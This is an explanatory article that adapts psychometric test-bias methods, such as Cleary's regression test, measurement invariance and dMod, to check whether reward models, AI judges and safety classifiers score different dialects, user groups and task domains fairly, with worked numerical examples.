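# Are reward models and automated graders equally valid across task domains and user populations?

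## What are automated graders, and what would it mean for one to be equally valid for everyone?

An automated grader is a model that scores text in place of a person. The oldest kind is the essay grader, which testing companies use to mark exam essays. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) now use newer kinds, called reward models, AI judges and safety classifiers. Their scores affect what a chatbot learns to say and which messages a filter stops. Nobody checks most of these scores by hand, so a grader can work well on some people's texts and badly on others' for a long time before anyone notices. Psychologists who study school and employment tests have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, and most of the concepts for discussing it come from them.

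### Reward models, AI judges and safety classifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on human choices. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model until the chosen answers tend to score higher. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, use the standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers into the probability that people prefer the first:

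P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73 that the first answer is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of training constrains only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. A reward model can therefore rank the answers to one question well even if its scores for two different questions are not on the same scale.

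Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that pushes a language model towards answers with high scores. They also use them to pick the best of several answers and to filter training data. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), reward models that give a single number remain the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though that number has to compress the preferences of people who disagree.

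An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to evaluate a text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for rating an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and for choosing the better of two answers. A judge can also compare an answer with a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where its own knowledge may fail. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports that judges are used in training, in benchmarks and in checks on finished applications. Judges are also used to clean data. In *DKL* (2026), a study of how language models acquire new knowledge, a judge rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only the pairs that scored 10. This reduced one set from 425 pairs to 313. The filter caught about 71% of the pairs that people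 had marked as ill-formed.

A safety classifier reads a user's prompt or a model's answer and labels it harmful or harmless. Some of the current classifiers that *TRACE* (2026) describes also return a numerical score, a risk category or an explanation. The label usually depends on a score and a threshold, which developers can set on a separate batch of examples, as *PGuard*'s (2026) did. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard shows. It has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. Its strict mode treats such content as unsafe and its loose mode treats it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scores 91.4 in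 strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Presumably the people who labelled the two benchmarks applied different standards of harm. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode on each benchmark; either mode, held fixed, averages about 86. Besides blocking messages, the classifier can interrupt an answer while a model is still writing it, or supply a training signal for safer behaviour.

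### Validity, reliability and the criterion

A score is valid for a purpose to the extent that evidence and theory support using it that way. The psychologist Samuel Messick's definition of validity, which the testing organisation ETS uses in its guidance on fairness, refers to "inferences and actions based on test scores", so the same grader can be valid for one use and not for another. For example, a reward model may work well for choosing between two answers to the same question but poorly for deleting every training example that scores below 3, because its training did not give a score of 3 a fixed meaning.

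To check validity, researchers usually compare the score with a criterion, the outcome it should predict. For a college admissions test the criterion might be later grades. For a reward model it is which answer people choose, and for a safety classifier it is a human label. (Human ratings can themselves favour one group, in which case a grader may predict them perfectly and inherit the fault.)

Reliability is the consistency of scores, measured as the share of their variation that is not random error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation reflects true differences in quality and 30% is error. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain that random error lowers reliability, while systematic error reduces validity and can leave reliability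 unchanged.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a grader that was consistent but inaccurate. The judge was meant to count hallucinations, or falsehoods that a model asserts as true, in a system of several cooperating language models. It instead counted any incompatible statement, including reports in which one model pointed out another's mistake. Three capable judges, scored in the same way, made the same error, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. The error was also associated with one of the conditions being compared, so it biased the result, whereas random error would only have added noise. If a grader's errors were associated in the same way with one of two groups of writers, the grader would be biased.

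An automated grader can be much more consistent than it is accurate. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only style or layout. Others changed the substance, for instance from a method that may help in one river basin to a method that helps in all of them, and human annotators decided which way each edit moved the claim. At settings that made the judges comparably steady, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. A judge that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score on the harmless edits. The study tested only for overreach, and judges may well detect other flaws more readily.

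Reliability coefficients can also mislead because they depend partly on how much the graded texts differ in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the correct marks. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. So a group whose texts are all about equally good will show a low coefficient of this kind even with a flawless grader. Only comparison with the correct marks showed that the judge was lenient: it credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked 0.1% of those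 that were there.

### Five meanings of "test bias"

People who argue about biased tests often mean different things by "biased". Warne, Yoon and Price (2014), in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, found five meanings in use. The last column of the table applies each meaning to automated graders, using an invented example.

| Meaning | In a test | In an automated grader |
|---|---|---|
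| Mean difference | One group scores higher on average. | Essays by native speakers get higher average marks than essays by learners. |
| Differential prediction | The score predicts the outcome differently in two groups. | Two answers have the same reward-model score, but older users rate theirs lower than younger users do. |
| Differential item functioning | People of equal ability from different groups have unequal chances on one question. | On the checklist line "clear wording", a judge fails texts in one dialect more often than equally clear texts in another. |
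| Differing factor structure | The questions group together differently in two groups. | A judge rates fluency and accuracy separately for native speakers, but for learners the two ratings rise and fall as one. |
| Unequal consequences | Use of the test leaves one group worse off. | A safety filter cuts one community off from a service more often than others. |

Warne and colleagues count differential prediction, item functioning and factor structure as technical bias because these concern what a score means, though they have serious doubts about how to interpret differences in prediction. They treat a test's consequences as a matter of fairness. For example, women score higher than men on the Beck Depression Inventory, a common questionnaire, and so may receive a diagnosis and medication more often. Warne and colleagues consider whether that is acceptable to be a moral question for legislatures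 and courts, which statistics cannot settle.

Bias in a single test question is hard to spot by reading it. In the American court case *PASE v. Hannon*, the judge read through two intelligence tests and picked out eight questions as biased against Black children. Researchers later analysed the answers and found that none of the eight worked differently for Black and white children. This kind of analysis usually matches people on their total score and then compares them on one question. That is circular, because it assumes that the total, which includes the question, is unbiased. It would therefore mostly miss an AI judge that is slightly too harsh on one group on every line of a checklist.

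AI judges have a problem similar to the factor-structure problem. Chehbouni and colleagues report that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. This is a validity problem even if it affects everyone equally, and it becomes a bias problem if judges conflate criteria more for some groups than for others.

People most often use "bias" to mean a difference in average scores between groups, a definition that testing specialists reject. Warne and colleagues give the example of a job-satisfaction questionnaire taken by medical interns, who work 80-hour weeks, and by tenured professors. The professors should score higher, and a questionnaire that showed no gap would be suspect. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a statement by the American association for educational measurement, likens blaming a test for such gaps to "blaming a thermometer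 for global warming". It also quotes the profession's joint *Standards*, which say that group differences should trigger "heightened scrutiny" but do not in themselves show bias. The *Standards* are the better guide here, because the thermometer comparison works only if someone has already checked the instrument against something else. NCME's claim that unequal schooling causes the gaps also needs evidence beyond the gaps themselves.

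Equal averages don't show that a grader is unbiased either. Suppose one group's answers deserve 80 points on average and another's deserve 70. A grader that gives averages of 80 and 70 is unbiased despite the gap. If it instead took ten points off every answer from the first group, the averages would be equal, but everyone in that group would be scored too low. Random scores would also give all groups the same average, but they wouldn't be valid for anyone. Even a grader without statistical bias can be used unfairly, which is why Warne and colleagues call the absence of bias necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

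### Three ways to be unequal

Warne and colleagues use the term "differential predictive validity" for two things that are better kept separate. Differential validity means that the score is more strongly related to the criterion in one group than in another, as measured by correlation or accuracy. Predictive bias means that the regression equation, the line that predicts the criterion from the score, differs between groups.

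Either can occur without the other. An essay grader's scores might correlate at 0.6 with teachers' marks among both native speakers and learners, while teachers give learners' essays half a mark more, on average, than native speakers' essays with the same score. The grader would then show no differential validity but would undervalue learners at every score. Alternatively, one line relating scores to marks might fit both groups, with teachers' marks scattered more widely around it for learners. Predictions would then be right on average for both groups but less dependable for an individual learner.

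Measurement invariance concerns the score's relation to the quality itself. The psychologist William Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for all x, y and g

X is the score, x is a value it can take, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the true level of the quality, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition is that texts of the same true quality must have the same distribution of scores, including its average and spread, whatever group they come from.

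Sühr and colleagues also model a score as X = α + λξ + ε, where X is the score, ξ is the quality of the text and ε is noise. The constant α sets the general level of the scores, and λ (lambda) is how strongly they respond to quality. If α is lower for one group, the grader marks down all of that group's texts by the same amount, good and bad. If λ is lower, the grader separates that group's good texts from its bad ones less sharply. Some researchers settle for metric invariance, a weaker condition that requires only λ to be equal across groups. That may be enough for picking the best of several answers to one user, because a constant penalty cancels out. A filter that applies one threshold to everybody also needs α to be equal.

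Invariance is hard to test in practice because nobody observes ξ. To test for predictive bias, researchers take the score as given and examine a criterion they have already recorded. To test invariance, they must take true quality as given, which they can only infer from a statistical model or from human ratings that stand in for it.

### Which groups, and which tasks

"Everyone" can refer to several populations, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others. For an essay grader, "everyone" means the writers whose essays are marked. For a reward model, which scores machine-written text, it mainly means the users whose preferences the score is supposed to represent. A safety classifier can fail the people who write messages, for example by flagging harmless messages in a dialect, and the people written about, for example by missing abuse aimed at one religion while catching abuse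 aimed at another. Raters are another population, because their choices are the standard for judging a grader, and a grader may predict some raters' choices better than others'.

A domain is a kind of task or material. Malik and colleagues test reward models in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Language can count as either a domain or a user population, since it marks a kind of text and also the people who write it. In most of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model with the best average scored 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u. Malik and colleagues built the domains by different methods, and low accuracy can come from hard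 questions as well as from a weak grader, so these scores alone don't show how much the model's trustworthiness differs between the two domains.

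## How does a regression test show whether a grader is biased against a group?

To check for predictive bias, testing specialists fit one regression line that predicts the criterion from the score in the reference group and another in the focal group, then see whether the two lines coincide. Cleary (1966) set out the approach in *Test Bias*, a report for ETS, though researchers usually cite the 1968 journal article that followed. Cleary asked whether the SAT, the American college admissions test, predicted grades in the same way for Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. A test counted as biased if the line fitted to all students together consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group. At two colleges in the east, the groups' lines did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the predictions for Black students were higher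 than the grades they earned, so Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour.

Most colleges kept no record of students' race, so Cleary had judges sort the students by their identification photographs. People who audit graders have a similar problem, because few datasets record a writer's dialect or a rater's age. Random errors in sorting people into groups generally make the two groups' regression lines look more alike than they are.

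The profession's joint *Standards* still define predictive bias in much the same way. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) quotes two methods from them. One compares the slopes and intercepts of two groups. The other fits a common line and looks for systematic deviations from it in any number of groups. The second method is convenient for a grader that works in thirty languages, but positive and negative errors within a group can cancel out in its average deviation.

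### The equation

The usual test puts both groups' lines into one equation:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

For an automated grader, X is the grader's score and Y is the human rating of the same text. G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group.

- b0 is the reference group's intercept, the predicted rating of a text that scores zero.
- b1 is the reference group's slope, the rise in the predicted rating for each extra point of score.
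- b2 is the focal group's intercept minus the reference group's.
- b3 is the focal group's slope minus the reference group's.

At any score X, the gap between the lines is b2 + b3X. A positive gap means that people rate focal-group texts higher than reference-group texts with the same score, so the grader undervalues the focal group at that point. If b2 and b3 are both zero, the two groups have the same line.

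Unless the researcher first subtracts the average score from every score, the coefficient b2 is the gap between the groups at a score of zero, which may not exist, as on a scale from 1 to 10. Aguinis and Culpepper describe b2 as an average effect over the range of scores, but that holds only after the subtraction.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a similar regression to study a language model that scores how well candidates fit a job. The outcome is the model's score, and the predictors are features of the candidate, such as a mismatch in skills, each multiplied by a group term. This shows whether the model penalises the same mismatch equally in different groups, but not whether its scores predict how people would judge the candidates, which is what Cleary's test is about. Both analyses can be run as a separate regression for each group or as a single equation. The paper notes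 that subtracting the coefficients of the separate regressions gives the same differences as the single equation, but the single equation also allows a direct statistical test of those differences.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge scores essays from 1 to 10 and teachers rate the same essays. In the reference group, the regression line is Y = 1.0 + 0.8X. The table compares this line with two possible lines for the focal group.

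| Judge's score | Reference group: 1.0 + 0.8X | Focal group, parallel line: 2.0 + 0.8X | Focal group, flatter line: 3.4 + 0.4X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 7.0 |

With the parallel line, b2 is 1.0 and b3 is 0. Anyone who uses the reference line to interpret the scores will underestimate the focal group's essays by 1 point at every score. Adding 1 point to each of that group's predictions would remove the error.

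With the flatter line, b2 is 2.4 and b3 is −0.4. The gap is 2.4 − 0.4X, which is zero at a score of 6. The reference line understates focal-group essays by 1.2 points at a score of 3 and overstates them by 1.2 at a score of 9. Adding a constant to the reference line can't correct both errors. b2 is also easy to misread because its value depends on which score is set to zero. If the researcher subtracts 6 from all the scores before fitting the equation, the lines stay the same but b2 changes from 2.4 to 0.

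Cleary measured errors from the common line, which lies between the groups' lines. If the two groups are equally large and have the same average score, the common line for the parallel case is 1.5 + 0.8X, which understates the focal group and overstates the reference group by half a point each. If only a tenth of the essays come from the focal group, the common line is 1.1 + 0.8X, which understates the focal group by 0.9 points and overstates the reference group by only 0.1. So a grader can badly misjudge a small group and still look accurate overall.

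Specialists disagree about whether the direction of the error matters. Warne and colleagues report that most testing experts worry little when the groups' regression lines are parallel and the common line overstates a disadvantaged group's results, because its members get more favourable predictions than their own line would give. Aguinis and Culpepper reply that a fair test should neither favour nor disadvantage any group. For automated graders, the answer depends on whether the group writes the texts or receives them. An overstated essay score benefits the student who wrote the essay, but users don't benefit when a reward model overstates the quality of the answers a chatbot gives to people like them.

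### Choosing between three models

Two groups' fitted lines are never identical in real data, so researchers compare three versions of the equation. The one-line model has only b0 and b1 and represents no bias. The parallel-lines model adds b2, which lets the groups differ in intercept. The separate-lines model also adds b3, which lets them differ in slope as well. Researchers traditionally start with the simplest model and test whether each added term reduces the prediction errors by more than chance would.

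An intercept test alone can miss bias when the groups' lines have different slopes. Suppose both groups in the example have an average score of 6 and the focal group has the flatter line. The parallel-lines model then estimates b2 as zero, because the groups have the same average score and the same average rating. A researcher who stopped there would call the judge unbiased, although it is wrong by 1.2 points at scores of 3 and 9.

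Significance tests also miss many slope differences. According to *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations*, earlier simulations put the chance of detecting one below 10% in samples as large as 400, under conditions common in social science. An audit of a few hundred essays that finds no significant slope difference is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are equal. (Random error in the scores can also create differences that have nothing to do with bias.)

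Aguinis and Culpepper choose between the models with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which estimates how well each would predict new cases:

AIC = −2LL + 2k

LL is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data, and k is the number of quantities it has to estimate. The model with the lowest AIC wins. For ordinary regression k is 3, 4 and 5 for the three models, because the spread of the errors counts as one quantity. Each extra term raises the penalty by 2, so it has to improve the fit by more than that. Aguinis and Culpepper's formula for −2LL shows how much this takes. With n texts, a new term pays for itself if

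n × ln(old squared error / new squared error) > 2

To lower AIC, the term must cut the total squared error by about 2% with 100 texts, but only 0.2% with 1,000. In a large dataset, AIC can therefore be lower for separate lines even if the slopes differ too little to matter. Adding a useless term also lowers AIC about 16% of the time in large samples.

Aguinis and Culpepper tested AIC on simulated data in which a tenth of the people were in the focal group and the reference group's slope was 0.5. They fitted each model to one batch of data and measured its errors on another. AIC mostly picked the model that predicted the new batch best, which was not always the true one. With 1,000 people and a true slope difference of 0.046, the parallel-lines model predicted slightly better than the separate-lines model, because there were too few focal-group members to estimate such a small difference well.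 With a difference of 0.162, the separate-lines model did better.

They then applied AIC to college grades, using high-school grades and SAT scores combined as the predictor. AIC favoured the separate-lines model in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latinx and white students. Each comparison covered one year's intake at one college. This is strong evidence against a single line, but the unanimity is hard to explain. The average intake had only about 120 Black students, so AIC should have favoured a simpler model in at least a few comparisons by chance. The AIC results also don't show how large the differences were.

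### Measuring the size of the difference

To measure size, researchers can use dMod, which Nye and Sackett proposed in *New Effect Sizes for Tests of Categorical Moderation and Differential Prediction* (2017). It is the average gap between the two lines, weighted by how often each score occurs in the focal group and divided by the standard deviation of the reference group's ratings. The documentation for a statistical package that calculates it, RDocumentation's *compute_dmod_par*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

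dMod = (1 / SD) ∫ f(X) [(reference line at X) − (focal line at X)] dX

SD is the standard deviation of the reference group's ratings, and f(X) is the distribution of scores in the focal group. The formula subtracts in the opposite order from the gap b2 + b3X, so a negative dMod means that the reference line underpredicts the focal group's ratings.

If teachers' ratings in the reference group have a standard deviation of 2, the parallel lines in the example give a dMod of −0.5, meaning that the judge undervalues focal-group essays by half a standard deviation on average.

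For straight lines, the weighted average equals the difference at the focal group's average score. With the flatter line, dMod is −0.6 if the focal group's average score is 3, zero if it is 6, and +0.6 if it is 9, even though the grader's lines are the same in all three cases. Audits of beginners' essays and advanced students' essays could therefore produce opposite results for the same grader, and both results could be correct for the essays examined.

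Opposite errors cancel in this signed version, so an unsigned version averages the absolute differences instead. If the focal group's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the signed dMod is zero, but the unsigned one is about 0.32. Understatement below 6 and overstatement above 6 each contribute about 0.16. RDocumentation also describes separate measures for underprediction and overprediction, and for the smallest and largest differences over the range of scores.

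The choice between AIC and dMod is part of a wider dispute over how to judge whether a test is biased. Dahlke and Sackett used dMod in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems* (2021) and confirmed the long-standing view that differences by race and ethnicity are small and that tests mostly overstate minority students' later performance. Dahlke's earlier dissertation, *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* (2019), derived simpler formulas for such effect sizes, along with their standard errors. Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett used dMod as the measure of whether bias exists, when it should complement significance tests. They add that a small average difference does not help an applicant whose performance the test underpredicted and whom a college then rejected.

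These results are compatible, since a slope difference can be real but have a small effect on average. For a grader, it seems best to report the slope difference, the average gap, and the gap at the scores where decisions are made. If a school sends every essay below 4 to a remedial class, it needs to know the gap at 4, which may differ from the average over all scores.

### Why a flatter slope can hurt a group's best members

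Suppose that in both groups, the judge with the flatter focal line gives scores that average 6, the teachers' ratings average 5.8, and scores and ratings each have a standard deviation of 2. The average error for the focal group is then zero. Because the standard deviations are equal, each group's slope equals the correlation between scores and ratings, which is 0.8 in the reference group and only 0.4 in the focal group.

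Among good essays, which teachers rate 7.8 (one standard deviation above average), the judge's average score is 7.6 in the reference group and 6.8 in the focal group. If the pass mark is 7 and both ratings and scores are normally distributed, about 69% of good essays pass in the reference group, compared with 46% in the focal group. For weak essays, which teachers rate 3.8, the pass rates are about 2% and 16%. These differences offset each other, so 31% of all essays pass in each group. Comparing the groups' average scores, overall pass rates or average errors would therefore not reveal that the judge favors weak writers in the focal group at the expense of good ones.

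This is consistent with the table, in which the reference line overstates teachers' ratings of focal-group essays that score 9, because the two findings concern different essays. Many focal-group essays that score 9 reach it partly by luck, so teachers rate them lower than the score suggests. The finding here concerns essays that teachers rate highly, many of which do not score 9.

A flatter slope doesn't always have this effect. A grader without a top score might correlate with the ratings at 0.8 in both groups but spread the focal group's scores twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 4. The focal line is again 3.4 + 0.4X, but the good essays in that group now average 9.2, well above the reference group's 7.6, so good writers in the focal group benefit. Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that researchers looking for a difference between groups may mean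 a difference in slope or a difference in correlation, which are separate questions. An audit should therefore report each group's slope, correlation and spread of scores.

### Adapting the test to reward models

Reward models learn from choices rather than ratings, so the test needs a different outcome: the log-odds that people prefer answer a to answer b. If p is the probability that they prefer a, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. The predictor is the reward margin,

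m = r(a) − r(b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a form of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the log-odds of one response being preferred to another equal the margin between their rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, on reward differences. An audit can fit the same regression to new choices and add terms for the group.

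Copying Cleary's equation directly would give

log-odds = b0 + b1m + b2G + b3mG

where G shows which group the comparison belongs to. It might record who made the choice, or the dialect of both answers. Within a single group, the equation reduces to an intercept c and a slope s:

log-odds = c + sm

The labels a and b are arbitrary, however. Swapping them reverses the sign of the margin and of the log-odds, so the same choice must also satisfy

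−log-odds = c − sm

Adding these two equations gives 0 = 2c, so c must be zero. This is true of each group separately, which means that b0 and b2 both vanish and leave

log-odds = (b1 + b3G)m

Groups can differ only in slope. Suppose the slope is 1 for younger users and 0.5 for older users. When the reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, younger users prefer that answer 88% of the time and older users 73% of the time. The reward model still gives the higher score to the answer that most older users prefer, but its margins overstate how reliably they prefer it. If the slope for a group were zero, the rewards would not predict that group's choices, and if it were negative, the group would tend to prefer answers with lower rewards.

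The argument fails if a always means the answer on the left of the screen, because people may favour whichever answer they read first, and an intercept would then measure that habit. It also fails if the data are in the common format that always lists the chosen answer first. The outcome is then "a preferred" in every row, so the fitted intercept grows towards infinity. Randomly swapping the answers, or leaving out the intercept, solves this.

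### When the two answers differ in dialect

A reward model might subtract a fixed amount from every answer in a particular dialect. Pairs in which both answers use the dialect can't reveal this, since the penalty cancels. Pairs that mix the dialect with the standard language can. Let D be 1 if only answer a is in the dialect, −1 if only answer b is, and 0 if both or neither are. The equation becomes

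log-odds = b1m + dD

The dialect term can stay in the regression, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of D along with everything else. If d is positive, people like answers in the dialect more than their rewards predict, so the grader undervalues those answers, and if d is negative, the grader overvalues them.

For example, suppose b1 is 1 and d is 0.5. When a dialect answer and a standard answer have equal rewards, people prefer the dialect answer about 62% of the time. Dividing d by b1 gives the penalty in reward points, which here is 0.5. If every dialect answer's reward were raised by 0.5 points, people would be evenly split between dialect and standard answers with equal rewards. If b1 were 0.5, the same d would mean a penalty of 1 point.

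The dialect term, d, compares the rewards with people's own choices between the answers, whereas a gap in average rewards may only mean that the dialect answers are worse. The test takes people's choices as the standard, so d will be zero if the raters are biased against the dialect and the reward model has learned the same bias.

### Offsets that comparisons cannot detect

Suppose a reward model adds a constant c to the reward of every answer to a particular prompt. The margin between any two of those answers is

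(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

The constant cancels out, so ordinary preference data doesn't prevent a reward model from giving lower rewards to all answers to prompts in one dialect.

Such an offset matters when someone applies a fixed cutoff. Suppose a developer keeps only training examples with a reward of at least 3. If two answers to a prompt have rewards of 3.5 and 2.5, the developer keeps the first. If the prompt is in a dialect for which the reward model subtracts 1 from everything, the same answers get 2.5 and 1.5, and the developer discards both. The predicted probability that people prefer the better answer is 73% either way, so a test on pairs would not detect the offset, even though the filter would remove much of the dialect from the training data. Comparing average rewards can mislead too, because a chatbot may seem to serve one language worse than another when only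 the offset differs.

To detect such an offset, researchers need human judgements that are comparable across prompts. They could have people rate individual answers and then apply Cleary's original equation, with the reward as X and the rating as Y. They could also have people compare answers to different prompts, which would help because the constants for two different prompts don't cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason, arguing that they improve annotation quality on average because the answers tend to differ more. But raters may find it hard to judge whether a recipe is a better answer than a piece of legal advice.

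### Adapting the test to safety classifiers

For a safety classifier, the criterion is usually a yes-or-no label from a human annotator. Logistic regression again replaces the straight line:

log-odds that the message is harmful = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

X is now the classifier's score, and G marks the group that wrote the message or the group it is about. Both intercepts can stay, because each message has its own score and there is nothing to swap. A high score now counts against the writer, which affects how to interpret the sign of the gap. A negative gap means messages from the focal group are less often harmful than other messages with the same score, so the classifier overstates their harm.

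Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference group's log-odds of harm at score X are −4 + 8X. At a score of 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so half of the group's messages with that score are harmful. If the focal group's log-odds are −5 + 8X, only 27% of its messages with that score are harmful. A filter that blocks every message scoring 0.5 or higher therefore holds the focal group to a stricter standard. To start blocking both groups' messages at the same 50% risk of harm, it would need a cutoff of 0.625 for the focal group.

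A slope difference produces errors of both kinds. If the focal group's log-odds are −2 + 4X, the two groups' curves meet at a score of 0.5. At a score of 0.9, about 96% of the reference group's messages are harmful, compared with 83% of the focal group's. At 0.1, the figures are 4% and 17%. The classifier therefore overestimates the chance of harm for the focal group's high-scoring messages and underestimates it for the low-scoring ones. If the messages are about the focal group rather than by it, the error at 0.1 may be more serious, because it lets abuse through. Even when the curves coincide, the groups can have different error rates at a threshold.

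A slope difference may exist on one scale but not on another. In the first of these examples, the lines are parallel in log-odds, but in probabilities the gap is 23 percentage points at a score of 0.5 and only 3 points at a score of 1. A researcher who fitted straight lines to the yes-or-no labels could find a slope difference where the logistic test finds none. Rohrer and Arslan show that the choice of scale can make such differences appear or disappear for yes-or-no outcomes and for ratings with a floor or a ceiling. A judge that can't give more than 10 may therefore seem to work differently for a group whose essays are mostly excellent. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the scale before they see the results and by reporting the gap in probabilities at the cutoff the filter uses.

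## When is an intercept or slope difference not caused by the grader's bias?

Cleary's test shows whether two groups' regression lines differ, but not why. The grader may treat the groups differently, but the lines can also differ because scores contain random error, the groups' texts differ in something the score doesn't measure, people rated only some of the texts, or the rating scale has a top and a bottom. These other causes can also hide a real bias.

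### How random error moves the lines

Aguinis and Culpepper derive the effect of random error from the standard model of a test score. The observed score X is the true score T plus random error E, and the criterion Y depends on the true score:

X = T + E

Y = β0 + β1T + e

β0 and β1 are the true intercept and slope, and e stands for everything else that affects the criterion. Researchers can't observe T, so they regress Y on X. In a large sample, this gives a slope b1 and an intercept b0 of

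b1 = β1r + v

b0 = β0 + (β1 − b1)μ

Here r is the reliability of the score and μ is the group's average true score. The omitted-variable term v is the covariance of T and e divided by the variance of X, and it is zero if e is uncorrelated with T.

Suppose the true slope is 1, the true intercept is 0, the reliability is 0.7 and v is zero in both groups. Suppose also that the average true score is 0 in the reference group and −1 in the focal group. The observed slope is then 0.7 in both groups. The reference group's intercept is 0, but the focal group's is (1 − 0.7) × (−1) = −0.3. The lines are 0.3 apart even though quality and ratings are related in the same way in both groups.

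In the reference group, a text that scores 0 is average, so errors that raise scores and errors that lower them balance out among such texts. In the focal group, a score of 0 is one point above average, and texts that score that far above average have usually been helped by error. The true quality of these focal-group texts averages −0.3, and so do their ratings. To someone who interprets scores using the reference group's line, the grader therefore seems 0.3 points too generous to the focal group.

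This gap equals (1 − r) times the difference between the groups' average true scores, so it grows as scores become noisier. An auditor who knows the reliability, r, can remove the gap by dividing the observed slope by r and recalculating the intercepts, which gives 0 for both groups here. Aguinis and Culpepper report that when Culpepper and colleagues (2019) modelled the error in the test in college admissions data, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant intercept differences stopped being significant.

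An auditor can check this more directly with an AI judge by running it several times on the same text and averaging the scores. If all of the error varies from run to run, averaging five runs raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.92 and shrinks the gap in the example from 0.3 to 0.08. Averaging does not reduce errors that the judge repeats on every run.

### Why the direction of the regression matters

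An auditor might instead compare the grader's scores for texts with the same human rating. Suppose the human ratings in the example also have a reliability of 0.7, with errors unrelated to the grader's. The predicted grader score is then 0.7Y in the reference group and 0.7Y − 0.3 in the focal group. At the same human rating, the grader scores the focal group's texts 0.3 points lower on average, so it now looks too harsh on that group. The explanation is the same as before, except that the random error responsible is now in the human ratings. People probably overrated a focal-group text that has a rating of 0, so a fair grader tends to give it a lower score.

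The same effect can hide a real penalty. If the grader deducts d points from every focal-group text, the focal line in Cleary's regression becomes 0.7X − 0.3 + 0.7d. When d is about 0.43, this line coincides with the reference line and the test detects no bias.

| Comparison (focal group minus reference group) | Fair grader | Grader that deducts 0.43 from focal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, at equal grader scores | −0.3 (looks generous) | 0 (looks fair) |
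| Grader score, at equal human ratings | −0.3 (looks harsh) | −0.73 (looks harsher than it is) |
| Average grader score minus average human rating | 0 | −0.43 |

Cleary's direction suits someone who has a score and wants to predict the rating. For that purpose the gap of −0.3 matters whatever its cause, because a school that used one regression line for everyone would overpredict the focal group's ratings by 0.3 on average, even with a fair grader. The reverse direction comes closer to testing what a writer would ask, whether the grader gives equally good texts equal scores, but it tests this only if the human ratings are nearly free of error or the auditor corrects for the error.

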